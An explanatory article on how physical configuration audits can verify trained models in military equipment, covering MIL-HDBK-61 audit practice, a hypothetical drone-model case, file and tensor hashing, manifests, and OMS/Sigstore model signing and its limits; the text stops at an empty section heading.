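# Physical configuration audits of trained models: what hashes, signatures and build records can prove

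## What does a physical configuration audit check?

A physical configuration audit (PCA) is a formal check that an item, as built, matches the documents that describe it. The US Department of Defense and its contractors audit hardware and software this way, usually around the transition from development to production. The audit does not test how well the item works. For example, an inspector can open a radio and confirm that it contains the part shown in the drawing, but other tests are needed to establish whether the radio works in the rain.

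Some military equipment now also carries a trained model, which is software whose behavior comes mostly from numbers a computer adjusted while working through examples, and only in small part from instructions a programmer wrote. A buyer still has to establish that the model on board is the model in the documents. The tools for this come largely from computer security and include cryptographic hashes, digital signatures, records of how the developer built the model, and processors that sign a statement of what they are running. Comparing these tools with the traditional audit makes it easier to judge what they can prove.

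### The definitions and the handbooks behind them

The terms come from configuration management, the practice of keeping a product consistent with its records throughout its life. The Department of Defense handbook *MIL-HDBK-61A* (2001) defines a configuration item as any hardware, software or combination of the two that serves an end use and that a program manages as a separate unit. An engine or a radar's software can be a configuration item. The product baseline is the approved documentation of the item's detailed design, against which engineers judge every later change. It can range from a part number to a full disclosure of the design, depending on what the government is buying.

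A physical configuration audit (PCA) compares an item's "as-built" configuration with its technical documentation to establish or verify the product baseline. A functional configuration audit (FCA) examines the item's functional characteristics, mostly through test results, to verify that the item meets the requirements in its specification. A mismatch in a PCA does not always mean that the item is wrong. The handbook also counts inadequate or erroneous documentation as a deficiency, and sometimes the drawing needs correcting instead of the item.

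MIL-HDBK-61B replaced MIL-HDBK-61A on April 7, 2020. According to *Standardization Stars* (2021), an issue of the Defense Standardization Program's *DSP Journal*, the new edition is 60% smaller because most of the detail is now in standards maintained by SAE International, an engineering standards body. The ANSI web store lists the Department of Defense's *Configuration Management Guidance* as MIL-HDBK-61B(1), which suggests that the department has since issued a first change. The general standard is SAE International's *EIA649C Configuration Management Standard* (2019), and its companion for military purchases is SAE International's *EIA649_1A Configuration Management Requirements for Defense Contracts* (2020). The Department of Defense (2020) issued 61B for guidance only, and nobody can cite it as a requirement. The binding terms for an audit come from a standard such as EIA-649-1A, once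 the buyer has tailored it and written it into the contract.

61B also aligns its definitions with SAE's, so the wording in force may differ from that of 2001. The substance seems stable, though, since the Defense Acquisition University's guidance page, *Physical Configuration Audit*, defines the audit in nearly the same words as the old handbook. The fullest account of how to conduct an audit is in the Department of Defense's *Configuration Management* (1992), better known as MIL-STD-973, which the department was already phasing out when it published the first MIL-HDBK-61 in 1997.

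### When the audits happen and who conducts them

Under the 1992 standard, a PCA could not start unless the FCA was complete or in progress. There is little point in freezing the description of an item that fails its tests. The Department of Defense's *Systems Engineering Guidebook* (2022) keeps the same order. It puts the FCA under the same heading as the system verification review, followed by the production readiness review and then the PCA.

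Hardware PCAs tend to wait for the first production units, because the units a contractor builds during development are often pre-production prototypes. For software, the Department of Defense explained in the 2001 handbook, the design that passes the FCA normally becomes the production design. A program can therefore run the software PCA during development, together with the FCA. For a whole system, DAU puts the PCA after operational testing and before the decision to start full-rate production, and warns that auditing later may be too late to keep costly defects out of the production line.

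In 1992 the government and the contractor each supplied a co-chair and together chose the unit for the PCA. The government then approved the audit, approved it contingent on further work, or rejected it as seriously inadequate. With procurement reform in the 1990s, the department began to buy against performance specifications where it could, leaving the detailed design to the contractor. Under the 2001 handbook, the government normally conducts the FCA where it controls the performance specification, and whichever side controls the detailed design conducts the PCA. A contractor that controls the detailed design still has to conduct an internal PCA to set a product baseline. A government that buys a proprietary model on these terms would depend on the developer's own audit for the claim that the model matches its documents.

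The handbook also advises repeating the PCA when a production line restarts after several years, or when a new contractor takes over an item that is difficult to make.

### How a team audits ordinary software

For software, the Department of Defense's 1992 standard called for a detailed audit of design documentation, listings (the program's code, line by line), and operation and support documents. Its sample checklist also included the manuals, the FCA minutes, a list of approved and outstanding changes, and the version description document, which identifies the version the contractor is delivering. DAU's page still includes listings. The AFLCMC's *Physical Configuration Audit Checklist* (2018), an unofficial working aid from an Air Force directorate for business systems, opens with much the same material: the approved final draft of the specification, the approved changes, and the test procedures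 with their data.

NASA's handbook entry on software configuration audits, *SWE-084*, gives a civilian account of the same work. Reviewers confirm that the delivered version matches the one listed in the version description document. They compare individual modules with the design and the coding standards, and check that no "to be determined" entries remain in the specifications. NASA wants auditors who have no direct responsibility for the product, and recommends that they sample the records rather than read them all.

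The audit covers the delivered copy of the software as well as its text. In MIL-HDBK-61A, the "form" of software means its language and media, just as the form of a machined part includes its size and weight, so the team's comparison includes the disk or file package that the contractor delivers. The Department of Defense also counted the build instructions and the software engineering environment among the inputs to an audit, and allowed the government, where appropriate, to validate the contractor's process instead of physically inspecting the item. Evidence of how an item was made has therefore long been accepted as a partial substitute for inspecting it.

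The listings matter so much because a person can read them. For example, a specification might require a camera to switch off when its housing passes 70 °C. A reviewer can trace that requirement to the design description of the temperature control module, and then to the line in the listing that compares the sensor reading with a limit. If the limit in that line is 80 instead of 70, the reviewer has caught the error without running the program. The reviewer can also start from the listing and look for the requirement behind a line. If a line opens a radio channel and no requirement calls for one, the reviewer can ask the contractor what it is for.

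Reading source code is far from a complete defense against sabotage. A large program may have millions of lines, and a skilled saboteur can write lines that look innocent. The processor also runs a compiled version of the code, so the reviewer has to trust the tools that compiled it. Still, when a line worries a reviewer, there is usually a reason it is there, and often a person who can explain it.

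### What a trained model is, and what it lacks

A neural network, the usual kind of trained model, is a long chain of simple arithmetic. A network that recognizes vehicles takes in the brightness values of an image, and each of its many small units computes something like

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the x's are the unit's inputs, the w's and b are stored numbers, and f is a fixed function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The results from one layer of units feed the next, and the last layer produces a score for each type of vehicle. The stored numbers are the *weights* (b usually counts as one of them). The code fixes how the units connect, and the weights then determine what the network computes.

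*Training* sets the weights. A training program runs labeled images through the network, measures the error in the scores, and shifts the weights slightly to reduce it, repeating these steps many times. Nobody picks the value of an individual weight. *Inference* means using the finished network on new images, normally with the weights held fixed. *Quantization* means storing the weights in fewer bits so that the model fits smaller or faster hardware. Going from 16 bits to 8 reduces the number of possible values from 65,536 to 256, so rounding changes most weights slightly.

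An audit of a weights file can use two cryptographic tools, hashes and signatures. A hash, or digest, is a short fixed-length value computed from a file, and it changes if any bit of the file changes. Two people who compute the same hash from their copies can treat the copies as identical, because nobody knows a practical way to make two different files share a hash under a sound modern algorithm. A signature is a value that someone computes from a hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature to confirm who vouched for the hash.

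An auditor can compare a weights file with its baseline more exactly than almost any piece of hardware, because a hash shows whether the file matches exactly, while a machined part only has to fall within tolerances. The other part of a software audit, reading the software, is harder to apply to a trained model. A reviewer can read the code that connects the network's units and the script that trained it, but neither contains a line that distinguishes, for example, a truck from a tank. That distinction is spread across many weights, and no requirement in the specification traces to any single one.

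The 2001 handbook's definition of software documentation includes "computer listings, regardless of media", so a printout of the weights might technically qualify. At 50 numbers to a page, a network of 50 million weights would fill a million pages, and someone who read them all would learn almost nothing about how the network responds to a given image. The handbook also divides software into programs and databases, and a weights file does not quite fit either category. It holds data rather than instructions, but the program that uses it does not access it through a database management system. The closest precedent on the 1992 checklist is probably the review of database characteristics and storage allocation, which concerns how data are organized and stored.

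A baseline that consists of a file name and a hash resembles one that gives only a part number, which is one end of the range the handbook allows. It identifies the item but doesn't describe its design. A buyer may well accept that for a bought-in component whose maker keeps the drawings. The maker of a trained model has no such drawings, or at least none that explain what a given weight is for. Most of the assurance about performance therefore has to come from the FCA and its tests, and whether a matching hash shows that those results apply to the fielded system is a separate argument.

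### The case of the 200 drones

In a hypothetical purchase, an army buys 200 small reconnaissance drones, each with a camera and a vehicle-recognition network of 50 million weights. The contractor trains the network and tests it in 16-bit form. At two bytes per weight, the file is about 100 MB. The drone's chip works with 8-bit numbers, so the contractor quantizes the network to one byte per weight and loads the resulting 50 MB file onto every drone.

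The test results therefore belong to one file, and the delivered equipment carries another. MIL-STD-973 covered the hardware version of this situation. It required FCA test data to come from the configuration that the government was about to accept or release for production, in the form of a prototype or preproduction article. Read strictly, this rule would require the contractor to test the 8-bit network. The contractor might reply that the 16-bit network was the prototype. But the standard also required the contractor, before the PCA, to identify every difference between the production unit and the development unit that went through the FCA, and to certify or demonstrate that the differences did not degrade function. For a changed bracket, an engineer can often show this from the drawing. On the drones, almost all of the 50 million stored numbers have changed and there is no drawing to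 work from, so the contractor would probably have to run tests anyway.

The records of the 200 copies can also be wrong. The Department of Defense's 2001 handbook lists the reasons why records of fielded equipment go wrong, including unauthorized changes, cannibalization (taking parts from one unit to repair another), unfinished paperwork and carelessness. Its remedy is to inspect the doubtful unit against the approved documentation, as in a PCA, and then correct either the unit or the record. A crew that moves a computer from one drone to another, or misses a dozen aircraft during a model update, would create this kind of doubt. Hashing the file on each drone could quickly resolve the doubt, provided the baseline includes the hash of the 50 MB file and not only that of the 100 MB file the contractor tested.

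## What has to be hashed for a model to have an identity?

A hash of the 50 MB file identifies the weights on a drone. But the drone's reports also depend on several smaller files, and editing one of them can change those reports without changing the weights. An auditor therefore has to decide which files count as the model before computing any hashes.

### The parts that decide a model's output

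On the drone, an architecture file lists the layers of the network and how they connect. Preprocessing code crops and scales each camera image and converts it to the numbers the network takes as input. If the network learned from images in red-green-blue order and the code supplies blue-green-red, the scores will probably get worse even though every weight is correct. A label map gives names to the outputs, so that the third score means "truck" and the fourth means "tank". If someone swaps those two names, the drone will report trucks as tanks. A decision threshold sets how high a score must be before the drone reports anything.

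Suppose the army tested the drone with a threshold of 0.80. The camera films a tractor, the network gives it a tank score of 0.62, and the drone reports nothing. A technician who wants to miss fewer tanks later lowers the threshold to 0.50, and the drone now reports the same tractor as a tank. The hash of the weights file still matches the baseline, so an audit that checked only that hash would pass the drone even though nobody has measured its false-alarm rate at the new threshold.

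A language model's other parts can include a tokenizer, which splits text into numbered pieces, a chat template, which wraps each message in the markers that the model saw in training, and a system prompt, which gives standing instructions ahead of every conversation. They can also include an adapter, a small file of extra weights that changes how a larger model behaves without changing the larger file. In *Towards Efficient LLM Storage Reduction via Tensor Deduplication and Delta Compression*, Wang, Lan and colleagues (2025) sampled 1,742 model repositories from Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, and found that 388 held adapters. These were 22% of the repositories but only 0.09% of the sample's total size, so an auditor who looks mainly at the big files could easily miss an adapter.

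Both kinds of model also need a runtime library, which does the arithmetic. Two versions of a library may round or order their sums differently, which can move a score near the threshold across it. If the library belongs to another configuration item, such as the flight computer's software, the model's documents can cite that item's version and hash. Settings that arrive while the system is running are harder to cover. If a ground station can send a new threshold by radio, no hash of the stored files will show the change, so an auditor has to check the running model.

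For a compressed model, *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) adds the conversion recipe, calibration data and build environment to what has to be hashed. All three help determine the bytes of the delivered file.

### What the audit asks of SHA-256

SHA-256 is a US federal standard that reduces a file of any ordinary length to 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal characters. Cryptographers want three properties from such a function, which *Quantum collision finding for homomorphic hash functions* (2021) defines as follows:

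- **Preimage resistance:** given a hash, it is infeasible to find an input that produces it.
- **Second-preimage resistance:** given one input, it is infeasible to find a different input with the same hash.
- **Collision resistance:** it is infeasible to find any two different inputs with the same hash.

An audit relies on second-preimage resistance and collision resistance, which protect the buyer from different people. Second-preimage resistance prevents an outsider from replacing the approved weights with a different file that matches the hash already in the baseline. Collision resistance protects against a dishonest contractor, who could otherwise create a good model and a bad one with the same hash, submit the good one for testing and ship the bad one.

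Collisions are easier to find by brute force than preimages. According to *Using Hash-Based Signatures to Bootstrap Quantum Key Distribution* (2011), a generic attack on an n-bit hash finds a collision after about 2^(n/2) computations and a preimage after about 2ⁿ. For SHA-256, that means roughly 2¹²⁸ and 2²⁵⁶. A billion machines, each computing a billion hashes a second, would need about 11 trillion years to compute 2¹²⁸ hashes. Older functions are much weaker, and researchers have published collisions for MD5 and SHA-1, so the baseline should name the hash algorithm as well as the value.

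### Three ways to build a hash

A hash function processes a large file by repeatedly applying a compression function *h*, which turns a fixed amount of data into a short value. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025), which presents a system for checking models and datasets on graphics processors (GPUs), describes three ways to combine these values.

SHA-256 itself works *sequentially*. It cuts the file into blocks of 64 bytes, starts from a fixed value H₀, and computes

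Hᵢ = h(Hᵢ₋₁, Mᵢ)

for each block Mᵢ in turn. The last value is the hash. The drone's 50 MB file has about 781,000 such blocks, and the computer can't start on one until it has finished the one before. This is simple and needs little memory, but a machine with 64 processor cores can use only one of them on a single file.

In a *Merkle tree*, the computer hashes every block separately, so no block has to wait for another. It then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one value, the root, is left. Gan and Ghodsi use blocks of 8,192 bytes by default, which would divide the drone's file into 6,104 blocks under a tree 13 levels high. If one block changes, the computer has to rehash only that block and the 13 values above it, provided it kept the rest of the tree. The stored values also show which block changed. The root differs from the plain SHA-256 hash of the same file, even when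 the tree uses SHA-256 at every step, so the baseline must also include the tree's construction and block size.

A *lattice hash* adds the block hashes together instead of pairing them:

LtHash({M₁, …, Mₖ}) = h(M₁) + h(M₂) + … + h(Mₖ) mod q

Each h(Mᵢ) is a list of n numbers of d bits each. The computer adds the lists position by position and drops whatever overflows, which is what "mod q" means when q = 2ᵈ. For example, if each list has two 4-bit numbers, q is 16. If the first block hashes to (9, 14) and the second to (12, 3), the sum is (5, 1). If a new second block hashes to (2, 7), the computer subtracts (12, 3) from the old sum and adds (2, 7) to get (11, 5), without rereading the first block.

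Facebook's *Open-sourcing homomorphic hashing to secure update propagation* (2019) describes how the company uses a lattice-based homomorphic hash to check copies of a database that changes often. Updating this hash requires only the old sum and the change, whereas a Merkle tree allows fast updates only on a computer that stores the whole tree. A developer who retrains one layer of a large model could update the model's hash in the same way.

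The order of addition doesn't affect a sum, so someone could swap two blocks without changing the hash. Gan and Ghodsi prevent this by attaching each block's position to it before hashing. But their published listing for the per-layer version seems to attach only the layer's number. If code followed that listing literally, swapping blocks within a layer wouldn't change the hash.

The hash's length is a bigger concern. Facebook's lattice hash is 2 KB long, and Sentry's is 64 bytes, or 512 bits. *Elliptic Curve Multiset Hash* (2016) reports that AdHash, a related function that also adds hashes together, needs about 1,600 bits for 80-bit security (an attack of about 2⁸⁰ steps) and 4,096 bits for 128-bit security. In both cases, the security level is twice the square root of the length in bits. If that rule carried over to Sentry, 512 bits would give only about 45-bit security, which is within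 reach of ordinary computers. The two functions aren't identical, so this is a rough guide, but an auditor would be safer with Facebook's length or a Merkle tree built on SHA-256. For a drone model that changes a few times a year, plain SHA-256 is enough.

### A manifest for the drone

A manifest lets a single hash identify all of a model's files. The contractor first puts everything that belongs to the model in one folder and removes anything that doesn't. The contractor then hashes each file, lists the paths and hashes in alphabetical order, one pair to a line, and hashes this manifest. The manifest's hash goes into the product baseline.

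The table compares a possible manifest for the drone with the values an auditor might compute on an aircraft where one bit of the threshold file has flipped. The hashes are invented, and only the first 8 of their 64 characters appear.

| File | Contents | Baseline | Drone 117 |
|---|---|---|---|
| architecture.json | layers and connections | 7b19e0c4 | 7b19e0c4 |
| labels.txt | names of the vehicle types | c25d8f13 | c25d8f13 |
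| preprocess.json | image size, scaling, color order | 09ae61b7 | 09ae61b7 |
| runtime.so | library that runs the network | e4f7035a | e4f7035a |
| thresholds.json | decision threshold | 5186cd2e | b93a47f0 |
| weights.bin | 50 million 8-bit weights | a60c92d8 | a60c92d8 |
| *the manifest itself* | the six lines above | 3fd2581b | 86e17c94 |

A text file stores the character "8" as the bits 00111000 and "0" as 00110000, so a single flipped bit can turn a threshold of 0.80 into 0.00. The drone will then report every object it scores. On average, about half of the 256 bits in the file's hash will flip, and the manifest's hash will change too. The other five lines of the manifest will still match, so the auditor knows where to look.

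A flipped bit in weights.bin would change the hashes just as much whether its effect on the network is large or small. Flipping the lowest bit of a weight of 37 turns it into 36, which probably makes no visible difference, while flipping its sign bit turns it into −91. The auditor can't tell from the hash which bit flipped.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has published a standard format for such lists. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that one manifest can cover weights, configuration files, tokenizers and datasets, with a hash for each file and a signature over the whole list. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) demonstrates the signing software on a small IBM language model. After signing the model, the demonstrator deletes its configuration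 file, config.json, and the next check fails even though the weights are unchanged. They also remove a hidden version-control folder before signing, because the software would otherwise have included it in the model's identity.

Checking the files one by one would let users mix files that don't belong together, as Red Hat points out. Suppose the contractor issues a second release, with new weights and a new threshold tuned to them, and a crew copies the weights but forgets the threshold. Each file on the drone matches a hash that the army once approved, but no manifest lists that pair. The auditor should also reject any file not listed in the manifest, because otherwise somebody could add an adapter to the folder and every listed hash would still match.

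### The same weights in a different file

A file hash covers every byte, including bytes that don't affect the model's computation. Model files usually store weights as *tensors*, which are blocks of numbers such as all the weights of one layer. In safetensors, a common file format, a text header gives the name, shape, data type and position of each tensor, and the raw numbers follow (*CryptoTensors*, 2025). Adding a license notice to the header or copying the same numbers into another format changes the file's hash but not the weights. *TensorDex* (2026), a paper on model storage, notes that file-level hashing treats a file as indivisible, so after a single byte changes, the hash can't show what the file still shares with its earlier version.

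The alternative is to hash the tensors, which Wang and colleagues do to save disk space. Their system hashes each tensor, keeps one copy of any duplicates, and stores the original header separately so that it can rebuild the file exactly. Using file hashes alone, they found that about 1.18 million of the 5.69 million model files on Hugging Face were exact duplicates. Tensor hashes also detect identical layers in files that otherwise differ.

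Hashing the weights themselves can also expose a wrong label. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) studied saved versions of Pythia, a public family of language models, and required every training step within a version to have a different weight hash. This check stopped the study at the 2.8-billion-weight model, where files labeled as the standard version held the same weights as files from another version, whose name ("deduped") indicates training data without duplicates. The files had loaded normally and had plausible sizes, so checking only those two things would have missed the error. A military depot with two model releases of equal size could mislabel them in the same way.

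For two people to get the same tensor hash, they need a *canonical form*, a set of rules that turns the tensors into one agreed string of bytes. A comparison script in *BrainSurgery* (2026), a paper on editing weights, suggests what the rules must cover. It sorts the tensors by name, looks for names that one model lacks, and then compares shapes, data types and values. If the rules leave any of these out, a real change can go undetected. For example, six numbers have the same bytes whether they form two rows of three or three rows of two. Similarly, swapping the names of two layers with the same shape changes the network but leaves an unordered collection of tensor hashes unchanged.

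The rules also have to specify details such as byte order and the sign of zero. Computers can store zero with a plus or a minus sign, and the two are equal in value but hash differently. Even within Sentry, two methods would generally give different hashes for the same weights, because one joins all the tensors before cutting them into blocks and the other cuts each tensor separately. As published, both methods hash the numbers without the tensors' names or shapes.

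An auditor needs file hashes as well as tensor hashes because headers sometimes hold more than labels. In GGUF, a popular format for compressed language models, the file contains the tokenizer and chat template along with the weights, as Liu and Tsai describe, and a hash of the tensors alone would miss a change to either. The auditor should therefore use the manifest of file hashes for acceptance and the tensor hashes to work out what a mismatch means. Tensor hashes will quickly show if only the header differs, but they won't connect the drone's 8-bit file to the 16-bit file that the contractor tested.

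### How long hashing takes

Gan and Ghodsi timed the hashing of several models on a workstation with a 64-core AMD Threadripper PRO 5995WX CPU and an NVIDIA RTX A6000 GPU. Their largest model, the language model GPT2-XL, had 1.6 billion weights and a size of 8,623 MB. Hashing it on the CPU took up to 26 seconds, depending on the algorithm. Hashing on the GPU with their fastest Merkle tree method was 11 to 269 times faster than hashing on the CPU, depending on the model and the algorithm.

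The figure of 269 comes from GPT2-XL with SHA-3, a newer standard than SHA-256. With SHA-256 the gains on the same GPU were smaller, from 1.1 to 30 times across models and methods, because modern processors have special instructions for it. The comparison is also between a parallel method on the GPU and a sequential one on the processor. Spreading a Merkle tree over the processor's 64 cores would presumably have narrowed the gap. Hashing on the GPU also takes extra memory. Gan and Ghodsi's simplest method needs another 8,623 MB because it copies the whole model, while their fastest needs only 54 MB.

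The processor takes 26 seconds for 8,623 MB, or about 330 MB per second. At that speed, a 1 TB model, which would hold 500 billion weights at two bytes each, would take about 50 minutes.

Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, give more optimistic figures for processors. They estimate that checking 10,000 models of 50 GB each with SHA-256, one after another, would take 50 to 100 hours, or 6 to 12 minutes per terabyte. They also say that a model approaching 1 TB can take more than "tens of minutes". The two statements are hard to reconcile, although differences in hardware or storage speed could explain some of the gap.

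Spoczynski and Melara describe using GPUs to cut the time to hash a 100 GB model from minutes to seconds, and report that throughput grows almost in proportion to the number of models hashed at once, up to somewhere between 100 and 1,000. They also claim that hashing takes less than a millisecond per gigabyte. That can only apply to data already in the GPU's memory, because loading it over PCIe 5.0, the connection they cite, takes about 31 milliseconds per gigabyte at 32 GB per second. Transferring a terabyte would take at least half a minute, and longer if the disk is slower. A terabyte also wouldn't fit in the 48 to 80 GB of memory that they give for high-end GPUs, so their method loads one piece at a time, hashes it, frees the memory, and builds the Merkle tree from the hashes.

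These times matter to data center operators who want to check a very large model at every start, but much less in a physical configuration audit, where an hour's delay is acceptable. Hashing the drone's 50 MB file would take about 0.15 seconds at the slowest of these speeds. Even if the drone's own chip were 20 times slower, a crew could hash the weights on one aircraft in about three seconds, and on all 200 aircraft in ten minutes of computing time.

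## What does a signature on a model prove?

The manifest's hash identifies the drone's files, but the army still has to get that hash from someone it trusts. If the contractor sends the model and its manifest on one disk, someone who intercepts the disk can change the weights, compute new hashes and write a new manifest that matches. The interceptor can't forge the contractor's signature without the contractor's private key.

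### The layers of the signature file

The OpenSSF Model Signing format (OMS) wraps the manifest in three more layers and stores the result in a small file next to the model. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the guide to the software that implements OMS, describes each layer. Sigstore is an open-source project that provides tools and servers for signing software.

The software puts the manifest's list of files and hashes into an *in-toto statement*, a common format for claims about software. in-toto's *Statement layer specification* gives the fields. For the drone, with only two of the six files and shortened hashes, the statement might look like this:

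```
{
  "_type": "in-toto statement, version 1",
  "subject": [
    {"name": "thresholds.json", "digest": {"sha256": "5186cd2e"}},
    {"name": "weights.bin",     "digest": {"sha256": "a60c92d8"}}
  ],
  "predicateType": "model signature",
  "predicate": {}
}
```

The subject is the set of files the claim is about, the predicate type identifies the kind of claim, and the predicate holds any further details. Sigstore plans to use the predicate for information from the model card, the developer's description of a model and its intended use.

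The statement and its signature then go into an envelope called DSSE (Dead Simple Signing Envelope). The signature also covers the declared type of the contents, so nobody can pass the statement off as another kind of document. The outermost layer, the *Sigstore bundle*, adds the material a verifier needs to check the signature, such as a certificate.

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group under the standards body OASIS, explains these choices in *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025). A signature in a separate file works with any model format, whereas a signature inside the model would require changing every format. CoSAI also considered older envelopes, but found that one produces large signatures and another is complex to implement.

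### How to sign and verify a model

To sign the drone's model, the contractor runs the signing software on the model's folder. The software hashes the files, builds the statement, signs it and writes the signature file. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) recommends signing during training and checking the signature every time someone uses the model. If the contractor signs only at delivery, an insider could alter the weights before then, and the signature would cover the altered version.

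The army's auditor verifies the model in four steps:

1. The auditor tells the software whose signature to expect, by supplying a public key, a trusted certificate, or an account name and its login provider.
2. The software checks that the signature on the statement is valid and comes from that signer.
3. The software hashes the files on the disk.
4. The software compares these hashes with the signed list.

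Sigstore has no default for whose signature to trust. Anyone can make a valid signature with their own key, so a check that accepted every valid signature would also accept one from someone who had intercepted the model.

If all the steps succeed, the software prints "Verification succeeded." If one fails, its place in the sequence helps the auditor find the cause. An invalid signature on the statement means that someone edited the list, the signature file is damaged, or the auditor supplied the wrong key, and the auditor has not yet learned anything about the weights.

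If the signer's identity doesn't match, the files may be intact, but the expected party hasn't vouched for them. The mismatch could also be just a difference in spelling. IBM's *Signature verification*, which explains how to check the company's Granite language models, gives the signer's address in lower case in the text and with capitals in the command, so the army should record the exact form it expects. A certificate error usually means that the certificate has expired or that the auditor's computer doesn't recognize the authority that issued it.

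A hash mismatch means the signature is genuine but the files on disk differ from the ones the signer listed. Sigstore's guide describes this as compromised integrity, though the cause can be innocent. IBM tells users to make sure the large weight files have finished downloading, because the distribution system first puts small placeholder files in their place. According to Sigstore's *Releases*, newer versions give more detail about the cause of a mismatch. They also have an option to ignore files that the manifest doesn't list. An auditor should leave this option off, since an unlisted adapter could change what the model does.

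### Connecting a key to a signer

Checking a signature requires a public key. The key is only a number, so the army needs some reason to believe it belongs to the contractor. Maruseac and colleagues designed OMS to work with several ways of linking a key to its owner.

The simplest option is a *bare key*. The contractor generates a key pair and hands the public half to the army, perhaps in person when they sign the contract. The two sides don't have to trust anyone else, but the key has no name or expiry date attached, so the army has to keep its own record of whose it is. Sigstore's software supports keeping the private half in a hardware device that makes signatures without releasing the key.

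In a *certificate chain*, a certificate authority signs a document that links the contractor's public key to its name for a fixed period. A higher authority may have certified that authority, and the chain ends at a root certificate that the army already trusts. The army can then accept a new supplier's key without meeting the supplier, but a careless or compromised authority could issue a certificate in the contractor's name to somebody else. No certificate authority has signed a self-signed certificate, so it is little more than a bare key with a name attached.

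The third way, Sigstore's own, avoids long-lived keys. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes the steps. The developer, or the automated system that trains the model, logs in through an identity provider such as Google, Microsoft or GitHub. Sigstore's certificate authority then issues a certificate that links a new key to that account and stays valid just long enough to sign one model. The software signs the model and records the signature and certificate in a public transparency log.

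A *transparency log* is a list whose operator can add entries but can't remove them without detection. The log is a Merkle tree, like the ones for hashing large files, but with signing events in place of blocks. To prove that an entry is in the log, the operator supplies the hashes needed to compute the root from that entry. For a log of a billion entries, this takes only about 30 hashes, because each step up the tree covers twice as many entries. The log also records the time of each signing, so a verifier can confirm years later that the certificate was valid when the model was signed.

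Sigstore's announcement describes monitoring the log as a way to stop a rogue employee from passing off new models as the company's own. This seems too strong, because an insider with access to the company's account can still sign a model, and the signature will verify. The log makes the signing visible, but someone at the company has to watch for it.

### Signing on a classified network

A classified network often has no connection to the internet, and that rules out some of these methods.

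| Method | Signing | Verifying | After a theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare key | works offline | works with the public key on file | delete the public key from every verifying computer |
| Certificate chain | works offline | works with the root certificate on file | bring in the authority's revocation list |
| Public Sigstore | needs the internet | should work with the bundle and Sigstore's own keys on file | reject signatures that the account made after the theft |
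| Private Sigstore | works if the network runs the servers | works with the private servers' keys on file | as above, using the private log |

To sign with the public service, the contractor has to connect to the identity provider, the certificate authority and the log. It could do this on an ordinary network and then carry the model and bundle across. But the public log would show that a particular account signed something on a particular day. Sigstore's tool for signing software containers warns at startup that the signer's email address may go into the log and that nobody can remove it later. This public record is probably unacceptable for many military programs. Sigstore's model-signing software can use private servers instead, but the army would have to run an identity provider, a certificate authority and a log for a fairly small number of models. Using a certificate chain from an authority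 that already serves the network would usually be less work.

Revocation is harder to check offline. A certificate authority publishes a signed list of the certificates it has withdrawn early, and a connected computer can download the latest version. On an isolated network, someone has to bring the list in. If the list arrives every Monday and the authority revokes the certificate for a stolen key on Tuesday, the network will accept the thief's signatures for another six days. Sigstore's guide doesn't describe a revocation check for models, so the army should test whether its version does one and, if not, check the list separately.

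Expired certificates are likely to be a more common problem. In *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries*, Schorlemmer, Abu Ishgair and colleagues (2024) found that 15.0% of the 2023 signatures on Maven Central, the main site for Java packages, failed because the key had expired, and 0.5% failed because the owner had revoked the key. They also note that a verifier cannot tell for certain whether a signature was made before or after the key expired. A thief who obtains an old key can set a computer's clock back and sign with a date from when the key was valid.

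A drone may stay in service for 15 years, but the contractor's certificate might expire after three. The army could run a server on the classified network to add a trusted time to each signature. It could also verify the signature once, at acceptance, and put the manifest's hash in the product baseline under its own approval. Later auditors would compare the drone with the baseline, and the certificate's expiry would matter only if someone questioned the original acceptance.

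### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular private key vouched for these exact bytes. A certificate identifies the holder on an authority's word, and a transparency log records the time of signing. The signature doesn't show who trained the model, because anyone can copy someone else's model and sign it. Liu and Tsai point out that a signature on the drone's 8-bit file also doesn't link it to the 16-bit original.

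Someone who steals the key can produce signatures that no verifier can distinguish from the contractor's. Sigstore's short-lived keys reduce this risk, because a stolen key soon becomes useless, but they shift much of it to the login account. A thief who takes over that account can request new certificates until the contractor notices.

The signer may also never have examined the model. In the SolarWinds attack of 2020, attackers planted code in the build system of SolarWinds, a maker of network management software, and the company then signed the infected update with its own key. CoSAI cites the attack as a case of a leaked signing key, but it better illustrates this problem. Automatic signing of models could fail in the same way. The chip maker NVIDIA, for example, signs models just before publishing them in its NGC catalog. A screenshot in NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*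 (2025) shows the "Signed" badge on a copy of Llama 3.1, a language model trained by Meta. The badge means that NVIDIA vouches for the copy in its catalog, so a buyer who wants Meta to vouch for the weights needs a signature from Meta.

An old version of a model keeps its valid signature. Suppose the drone's first model often missed vehicles in snow and the contractor fixed this in the second. If a crew reinstalls the first model from an old memory card, the signature check will still succeed, because the contractor did sign those files. A check against the transparency log will succeed too, because the old entry stays in it. To catch this, the auditor has to compare the manifest's hash with the current baseline, or the contractor has to sign a regularly updated list of the versions still in use.

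Finally, two publishers can use the same name. Any user can upload a model to Hugging Face, and *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026) notes that the site's verified badges confirm an organization's identity without auditing its security. An impostor could copy the contractor's model name and sign a different model with a valid key. The auditor will catch this by checking the signature against the contractor's recorded key, but not by looking only for a "signed" label. Also, if the contractor gives a former employee's email address to a new employee, the new employee can make signatures that match the identity on the army's list.

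The same caution applies to where the army gets the key. NVIDIA's instructions tell users to download the model and the signature from its catalog and the certificate from another address on NVIDIA's site. An attacker who controlled all three downloads could replace them together, so a careful buyer would obtain the certificate by a separate route.

### CoSAI's claims and maturity levels

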